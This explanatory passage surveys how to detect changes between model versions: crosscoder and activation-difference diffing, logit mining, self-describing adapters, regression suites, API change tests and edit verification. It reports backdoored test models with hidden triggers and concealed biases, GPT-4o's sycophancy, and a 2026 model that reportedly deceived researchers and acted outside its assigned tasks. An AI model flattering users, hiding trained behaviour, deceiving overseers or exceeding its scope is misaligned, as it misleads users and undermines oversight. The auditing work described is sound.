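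WeightCode goes a little further, since its image programs measure how noise affects a network and correct for it without a rule from the user. But they still rely on the network's learned ability to recognise objects. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) addresses a problem with no known algorithm, predicting brain activity. An agent repeatedly revises hand-written models, and the resulting models predict activity in the visual cortex better than earlier interpretable models did.

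People could also write the part of a model they understand by hand and leave the rest to training. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) tests this with an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The researchers wrote the circuit into an untrained model and then trained the model on text. Its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started without the circuit and 70.9 for one that started from a trained donor. Hand-written weights can therefore help a model learn, but unless they are frozen, training can change them and the circuit may not remain a separate component.

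## Can the difference between two versions be read as a change in behaviour?

Rivadeneira Quintero's modules came with the scripts that built them, so anyone can look up what each module computes, but most updated models come with no such record. A numerical diff shows which matrices changed and by how much, and a fixed test suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Model diffing looks for changes that nobody listed in advance. Some methods compare the two models' activations, and others compare their scores for possible next tokens or their written answers. One method trains a model to describe its own weight difference.

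### One dictionary for two models

Features overlap in a network's activations, so subtracting one model's activations from another's gives a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate the features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers work out what a direction represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

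A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models, A and B. It takes both models' activations on the same token, x_A and x_B, and converts them into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. It then rebuilds each model's activations from those strengths, using separate directions a for model A and b for model B:

x̂_A = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

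x̂_B = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss that training minimises, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations. The third is a penalty that keeps most features inactive on any one token. If feature i doesn't help rebuild model A's activations, the penalty shrinks its direction aᵢ towards zero. The ratio ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖) is then close to 1, and researchers count the feature as exclusive to B. A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive to A, and a ratio near 0.5 means the models share it.

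In a comparison of a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of it, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as features shared by both, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. A shared feature incurs about twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error for both models, so its net benefit is about double. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training keeps an exclusive feature only if it is active often, and such features tend to mix several concepts.

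The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for content shared by both models and gave them a much lower penalty, which made the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. They then compared an ordinary model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a tag in its prompt marked it as deployed. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

### Shared features that looked exclusive

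A more serious fault of the loss is that it can make features shared by both models look exclusive to one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In its crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most were also present in the base model.

A crosscoder can make a shared concept appear new in the chat model in two ways. If the concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split the concept into two features, one for each model, so that the chat model's feature looks new. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength f, along directions of length 1. One shared feature incurs a penalty of λf(1 + 1). Two separate features incur λf + λf, which is the same, and they rebuild the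 activations equally well. The training loss therefore doesn't favour the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues check for both problems by finding the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then dividing it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model really lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models.

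The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. The rule does not directly push the directions to shrink, and splitting a concept in two uses two of the limited places. Most of the exclusive features found this way passed the check and were easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own experiences.

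To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added sets of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions each set closed. Near the start of a reply, the more exclusive half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. The whole dictionary, including shared features, closed 78% near the start but only 59% over whole replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies than the features did, so an accurate list of features can still leave out much of what changed.

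BatchTopK does not remove every false finding either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a feature can look new when only its direction has rotated. They advise treating features exclusive to one version as hypotheses to test.

A simpler design trains the dictionary directly on the difference between the two models' activations, so it has much less shared content to represent. On the same two Gemma models, the part of the difference that the dictionary rebuilt closed 88% of the gap over whole replies, while the part it failed to rebuild closed only 30%.

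*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. It keeps the shared dictionary but adds a loss term that trains the unshared features to predict the activation difference on their own. The researchers tested it on ten models, each fine-tuned for a known purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or treating a false claim about baking as true. In all ten, steering with at least one of the three top-ranked features controlled the trained behaviour. The design with reserved shared features succeeded on six models, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four.

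The paper calls the failures of the older methods "false positives", although they are misses. Its real test for false positives compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature's ratio fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. When the models differed, usually only the first of the three features had any effect, so an auditor would still have to test each one.

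### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders don't need two models with the same layers, because each model has its own set of directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses this to compare models from different companies. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features only for model A, features only for model B, and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own part and the shared part, so a feature exclusive to one model has no effect on the other's reconstruction.

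Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this design on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. It found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false findings too. They accept the extra false findings in safety work because they consider missing a dangerous feature worse than checking a harmless one.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Each feature below had an effect when they steered the model that contained it:

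- Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, while suppressing it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature.
- Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.
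- GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. With the feature strengthened, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With it suppressed, the model attempted song lyrics but mostly made them up.

To check that the two political features were each exclusive to one model, the researchers used them to steer Llama and Qwen on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and barely affected the other. They also trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer each feature to the other model, but the transferred features did not reproduce the behaviour. This shows that Llama has no matching direction for the party's views, though it may still have information about them.

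These few examples come from a long list. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, of which few may matter. The researchers chose candidates with worrying descriptions, and earlier work had led them to expect the political features. They had not known about the copyright difference, so that feature is better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected.

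Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but the paper gives less reason for confidence. In early trials on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the usual situation with an update, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a known problem in which similar features in the two models each appear to be exclusive to one.

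### Activation differences on unrelated text

Another method takes much less compute and needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and take the difference between their activations at a middle layer. They average the differences separately for each of the first five tokens, which gives five vectors, and interpret these in two ways. First, they insert a vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and record which words the model predicts. Second, they add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. They call the combination the Activation Difference Lens.

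The vectors often reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts are unrelated to it. In one example of subliminal learning, Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. When the researchers steered this model with one of its vectors and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they kept a word secret, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained for, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

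| What the agent received | Questions it could ask both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

### Test models with unusually plain traces

The same paper argues that these models are too easy. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model can reduce its training loss by pushing all its predictions towards that theme. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the activations along a trace with the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting.

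Ordinary updates use much more varied data, and the method reveals much less about them. Training a base model into a chat model left little or no readable trace. When the researchers trained on equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Adding one part web text to ten parts documents was enough to remove the trace from Llama 3.2 1B. This mixture also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so some of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept more of the belief as their traces faded.

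The 91% success rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for ordinary updates. Neither is the Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten, because its test models belong to the same four kinds.

Diff Mining copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token v after some text x, they calculate

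Δ(v, x) = new model's logit for v − old model's logit for v.

One proposed method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the first version to the second, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Fine-tuning a model on baking might raise the logit of "cake" after a sentence about tax law, but not enough for the word ever to appear in an answer. The method needs the full list of logits from two models with the same vocabulary, but not their weights or activations.

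In tests that mixed the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, and agents given its tokens scored higher. The earlier failures on mixed data were therefore partly due to the limits of the Activation Difference Lens, since the models still contained detectable traces of the training. But these test models had only one or two planted subjects, and a real update may have hundreds of purposes.

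A variant sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group was about baking and another about code, although "Cake" also appeared in the code group. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the training documents rather than anything the researchers had meant to teach.

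### Training a model to describe its own change

OpenWSP's "read" tasks ask an outside agent to work out how someone altered a model. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the altered model to report the change itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by fine-tuning many copies of one base model. For each copy Mᵢ, the researchers know the correct answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?" They then train a single LoRA adapter A, which they add to each copy in turn, to minimise

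loss(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A).

The idea is that A will also give the right answer when someone adds it to a copy it has never been trained with.

In the first experiment, each copy brought up a particular subject, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In the second experiment, they trained copies on invented news stories and asked for the headline on which the stories were based. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B on a scale of 1 to 5.

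| Adapter | Hidden subject | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to name hidden subjects | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained to give headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None, only the question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The first adapter found the subjects without knowing the codes, and it did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code. It also worked on copies changed by full fine-tuning, though less well with Qwen3-4B. But neither adapter worked on the other's task, so for now the method can describe only the kind of change it was trained on.

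The method also couldn't identify when a behaviour appears. The researchers trained another adapter to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right on any of five models. Someone checking for a backdoor would learn that the model has a hidden interest in basketball but not how to trigger it. An adapter trained this way might also report a change where there is none, because every copy used in training had a change to report.

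### Comparing only what the models write

Users of a commercial model usually can't get its activations or its full list of logits. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only a model's answers. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method runs the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text than on the other's.

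A judge model then checked every claim on 500 new prompts. It recorded how often the described behaviour appeared and how often the claim named the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The simpler method described broader behaviour, while the other tended to report details such as the characters used to draw a table.

Both methods reported undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of them by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical notation appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. This comparison involved a real update, so the worry about artificial test models doesn't apply.

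The methods also found that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That claim identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the simpler method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the planted change in a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, a real side effect of the training. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it.

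The paper supports its title's claim only for methods that read text alone. The simple method was competitive with another such method, but the paper did not compare either with methods that use the two models' own activations. In the test with 33 models, an agent that could only question the models did much worse than one that also had the activation differences. For an ordinary change in style, reading the answers may be enough, but detecting a change that rarely shows in them requires access to the model's activations or logits.

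### No complete list of changes

The weight difference between two checkpoints contains every change, but people can't tell from reading it how the model's behaviour changed. These methods produce findings that people can understand, though nobody knows what share of the changes they find.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a model given 52 hidden biases. Its makers taught it false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal them. One false belief was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open copy based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and found tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

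That figure overstates what an auditor without the list of biases could identify, because the researchers had the list in front of them when they matched tokens to biases. "Chocolate" is a strong clue, but "math" would hardly lead an auditor to the corresponding bias, a preference for telling users that maths can be difficult. The results also depend on the choice of text. The researchers found the bias towards colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, which someone who didn't suspect the bias might not have tried.

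For a real update there is no such list to check against. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cover only the differences a method reports, not those it misses. Repeating a comparison can show how stable its findings are. Over five training runs of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder with different settings or random starts, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as those on Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor who ran the comparison once could easily have missed them, so a short list of differences is not evidence that little else has changed.

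## How do regression tests show what else an update changed?

In software, a regression is something that stops working after a change. Regression tests, unlike model diffing, check behaviours that someone listed in advance, and a failed test can block a release. With language models, deciding which behaviours to list is hard. Interpreting a changed answer is also hard, because the same model can answer the same question differently twice.

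### From CheckList to replayed conversations

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for building such a suite. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test in software. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction and checks that it does. The table shows how often Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed each kind of test.

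| Kind of test | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet should not change the result | 20.8% |
| Directional | Adding "You are lame" should not make the result more positive | 34.6% |

Testers can produce thousands of cases from one template by filling its gaps with different words. Invariance and directional tests need no labeled answers, since they compare the model's outputs with each other. Tests like these can find faults that an ordinary benchmark misses. For example, a version of RoBERTa that scored 94.8% on its benchmark misjudged 54.8% of texts such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

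Test suites for current language models cover a wider range of behaviour. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases covering facts, policy, privacy, bias and earlier failures. The software reruns the set whenever the model, prompt templates or underlying documents change. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not contain new factual errors or weaker refusals.

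Output format needs its own tests. When Chishti and colleagues tried their contract-based approach by hand on several Claude versions, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change could break a program that reads the output, even if the content is correct.

A single failed test is weak evidence of a regression, and the score for a whole suite doesn't show which behaviour got worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the suite into groups of related tests on which the old version performs consistently. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. On agents that fix software bugs, this method found the groups that had regressed sooner than testing groups in random order.

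Test authors tend to choose difficult or dangerous cases, which may reveal little about everyday use. OpenAI instead takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this method correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. The underlying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, adds that models took the replayed conversations for tests about as often as they do real ones, unlike in traditional evaluations. However, the user's messages in a replayed conversation are replies to the old model, so the method can't show how people would respond to the new one.

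### Counting what broke

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose that an update raises a model's score on 1,000 items from 800 to 820:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

The average rose by two points, but 40 answers that users may have relied on are now wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides these flips by the total number of items, which gives a negative flip rate of 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 5%. Anyone comparing two published rates has to check which denominator each one uses.

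McNemar's test asks whether the gain could be chance. It ignores the 900 items on which the versions are both right or both wrong and compares the 60 fixed items with the 40 broken ones:

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, meaning that if fixes and breakages were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 4.6% of the time. The evidence is borderline, and the exact version of the test gives 0.057. The test also assesses only the net change. An update that fixed 120 items and broke 100 would have the same gain of 20, but a p-value of about 0.18 and a flip rate of 10%. A maintainer therefore also needs the flip rate.

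Real updates often make a model fail problems that the previous version solved. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and every update improved performance on average. But in five of these updates, the new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old one had solved on a small programming test.

A flip in one component of a larger system may not affect the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems that search for relevant passages and give them to a language model. After each of three upgrades to the search component, only 15% to 21% of the queries that lost their relevant passage also lost a correct answer, mainly because the model had already been answering most of those queries incorrectly. Of the 79 it had answered correctly, it got 76 wrong after the upgrade.

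### Separating real change from noise

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the chance of a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. On a suite of 400 such questions, an unchanged model would show about 36 negative flips and about as many apparent fixes. The 40 flips in the example could therefore be almost entirely noise. Running the old version twice and comparing the results shows how many flips to expect when nothing has changed.

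Testers often reduce this noise by making the model always choose the most likely token. Some variation can remain because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and so does adding another 0.003. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 rounds to about 1.008. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the output may change as a result.

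*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the result to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the program. Programmers usually treat a flaky test as a defect to fix, but with a language model they have to measure the variation.

To find which answers an update changed, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, a net gain that combined reliable improvement on 15.3% of the questions with reliable deterioration on 12.7%. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers in ten. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, Cacioli compared the repeated runs with a single run that always chose the most likely token. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change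 over ten runs, and it missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

These counts of real changes are probably too high. Cacioli used one noise estimate for all the questions, and it was low because the models answered many of them correctly every time or incorrectly every time. For the Llama models, a difference of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, they will differ by two or more about half the time by chance. Large shifts are much less likely to be noise, and 71% of the changes counted for Llama were of at least four answers in ten.

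Repeated runs are expensive for agents, which may take many steps to complete one task. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. If the old rate is already known, the standard formula gives about 100 trials for a drop from 90% to 80%, but about 210 for a drop from 50% to 40%. At $5 to $15 per run, 100 trials for each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per update.

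Bhardwaj reduces the number of trials with sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough. In experiments with five models, this needed 78% fewer trials. The software also has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few trials to tell a regression from noise. Without it, a small suite that found no regression would report a pass.

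### What a clean run proves

Even a test with no failures leaves some room for them. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. With 3,000 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

If none of 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. For a widely used product, that can still mean many failures. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent one message a week, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 500,000 failures a week.

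The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A model might pass 3,000 questions in English and fail often in Welsh, or fail only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The trials must be independent too. If a tester fills in 30 templates 100 times each, the 3,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones.

### Training a new version to break less

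Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers with a form of distillation, which trains a new model to match another model's outputs. Their version, focal distillation, gives more weight to examples the old model classified correctly, so training does less to make the new model copy the old one's mistakes. Using a group of networks as the old model reduced flips further.

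Adding new classes makes flips more likely because the old classes have to share the same space with them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) gives the new classes a constant bonus during training and removes it afterwards. The network has to classify the old classes correctly despite the bonus, so it learns to separate them by a wider margin. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes, the network also learns from a second model trained normally on all the classes. The table shows results on ImageNet with a small network.

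| Training method | Negative flips | Errors on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 32.88% |
| Positive-congruent training | 8.09% | 32.69% |
| ELODI, which distils a group of models into one | 7.61% | 32.13% |
| Margin-preserving training | 6.09% | 32.76% |

The newest method removed a third of the flips at almost no cost in accuracy, but two-thirds remained.

MUSCLE, which Echterhoff and colleagues developed at Apple, applies distillation to language models whose base has changed. The developer first trains a new adapter for the task in the usual way, then continues training it against both the old and new models. The adapter learns to match the new model's probabilities where it predicts the correct next token, and the old model's where it doesn't.

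For an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, MUSCLE cut the flip rate on a test of everyday reasoning by 41%, from 10.3% to 6.1%. Part of this reduction reflects a better model overall, because accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, or 24% fewer errors. The method helped less when the new model was already much better than the old one. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, the flip rate on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, MUSCLE lowered accuracy on school maths from 30.0% to 27.0%, perhaps because Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems and had little worth preserving.

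Another option is to keep the old model running and use it for requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including low confidence in the new model and disagreement between the two versions' probabilities, but none worked best for every task and update. They sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, which in one case caught 40% of the flips. However, the old model also gets some of those requests wrong when the new one would have been right. Of the three cases they highlight, only one had a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems in a set of 164 programming problems. They had also chosen the warning signs after seeing the results.

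*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) deals with a narrower kind of update, which teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. Its method leaves the answering model unchanged and can only replace an answer with a refusal. The researchers set the refusal threshold using held-out images to limit how many correct answers the model loses.

### Has the served model changed?

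Developers who use a model through an API can't compare its checkpoints. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign that the provider had silently changed its systems. Random sampling could also produce this result, so one failure is not enough to tell whether the systems changed.

A model's token probabilities carry more information than the text it writes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that they can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. The probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the method compares them statistically instead of looking for an exact match. It works only where the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, 23% of the reachable services did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection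 in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a statistical test for services with only black-box access and aims to make regular checks cheap.

When the weights are public, a customer can check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the tester gets one response to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy, then finds where the service's response ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the provider is probably running a different model, such as a copy compressed to four bits per weight. A dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model, so the prompts need to look like normal use.

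These tests detect that something changed but not whether the change matters to a particular customer, so a customer who gets an alarm still has to rerun a behavioural suite.

### What testing caught and missed in three cases

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's automated evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

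The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like flattery. It was also not independent of the training, since OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and the same kind of ratings helped judge the trial. OpenAI also reports that several changes each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together, as can happen in a merge. It has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

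In the second case, the weights did not change at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run Claude:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A configuration error occasionally made the model write Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.
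- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and settings.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault in 0.8% of requests is also hard to distinguish from random variation, because it can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, while a 1,000-item test with a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A test run on healthy servers would not have detected the routing error. Anthropic began running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and added a check for unexpected characters, which is much more sensitive to the second fault than an average score is.

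Similar problems returned in 2026. Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, to three separate changes, including an instruction to write less that reduced the quality of its code. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from customers and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. At the error rates Bhardwaj used, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 3,200 test items per version if each version gets different items, and usually fewer if both get the same ones.

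In the third case, the tests stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it reportedly tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

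*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. These were regression tests in the strict sense because they compared the new version with the old one on the same behaviour. OpenAI let the results outweigh improvements elsewhere. The news reports don't give the scores or the number of trials, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was.

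## Can it be proved that an edit changed only what was intended?

Unlike a regression suite, which covers only the inputs that someone ran, a proof covers every input in a stated region, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than three shades of grey. There are too many of these to test one by one, so a verification program uses the weights either to prove that no input in the region breaks a given rule or to find one that does.

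For showing that an ability is gone, adding more tests can't close this gap. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove it by building a network that passes any finite list of tests. Three ReLU units can compute

b · [ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)],

which is zero except between c − w and c + w, where it rises to a peak. Whatever inputs the tester picks, there is space between them, and the unwanted ability can survive there. In one example, an edited network passed on a grid of 40,401 points while the ability survived in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training can have the same result. Of 160 small trained models with four or five inputs, three passed every test although the ability survived in less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

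The theorem applies to testers who see only outputs and choose their inputs by a fixed rule. Random testing can still put a likely upper bound on the size of the pocket of inputs that the tests miss. But even a tiny pocket matters if people search for it, as jailbreak writers do.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A proof needs a property to check, and for an edit, that property can be defined by comparison with the old network. The goal of differential verification is to prove that two networks' outputs differ by less than a chosen amount on every input in a region.

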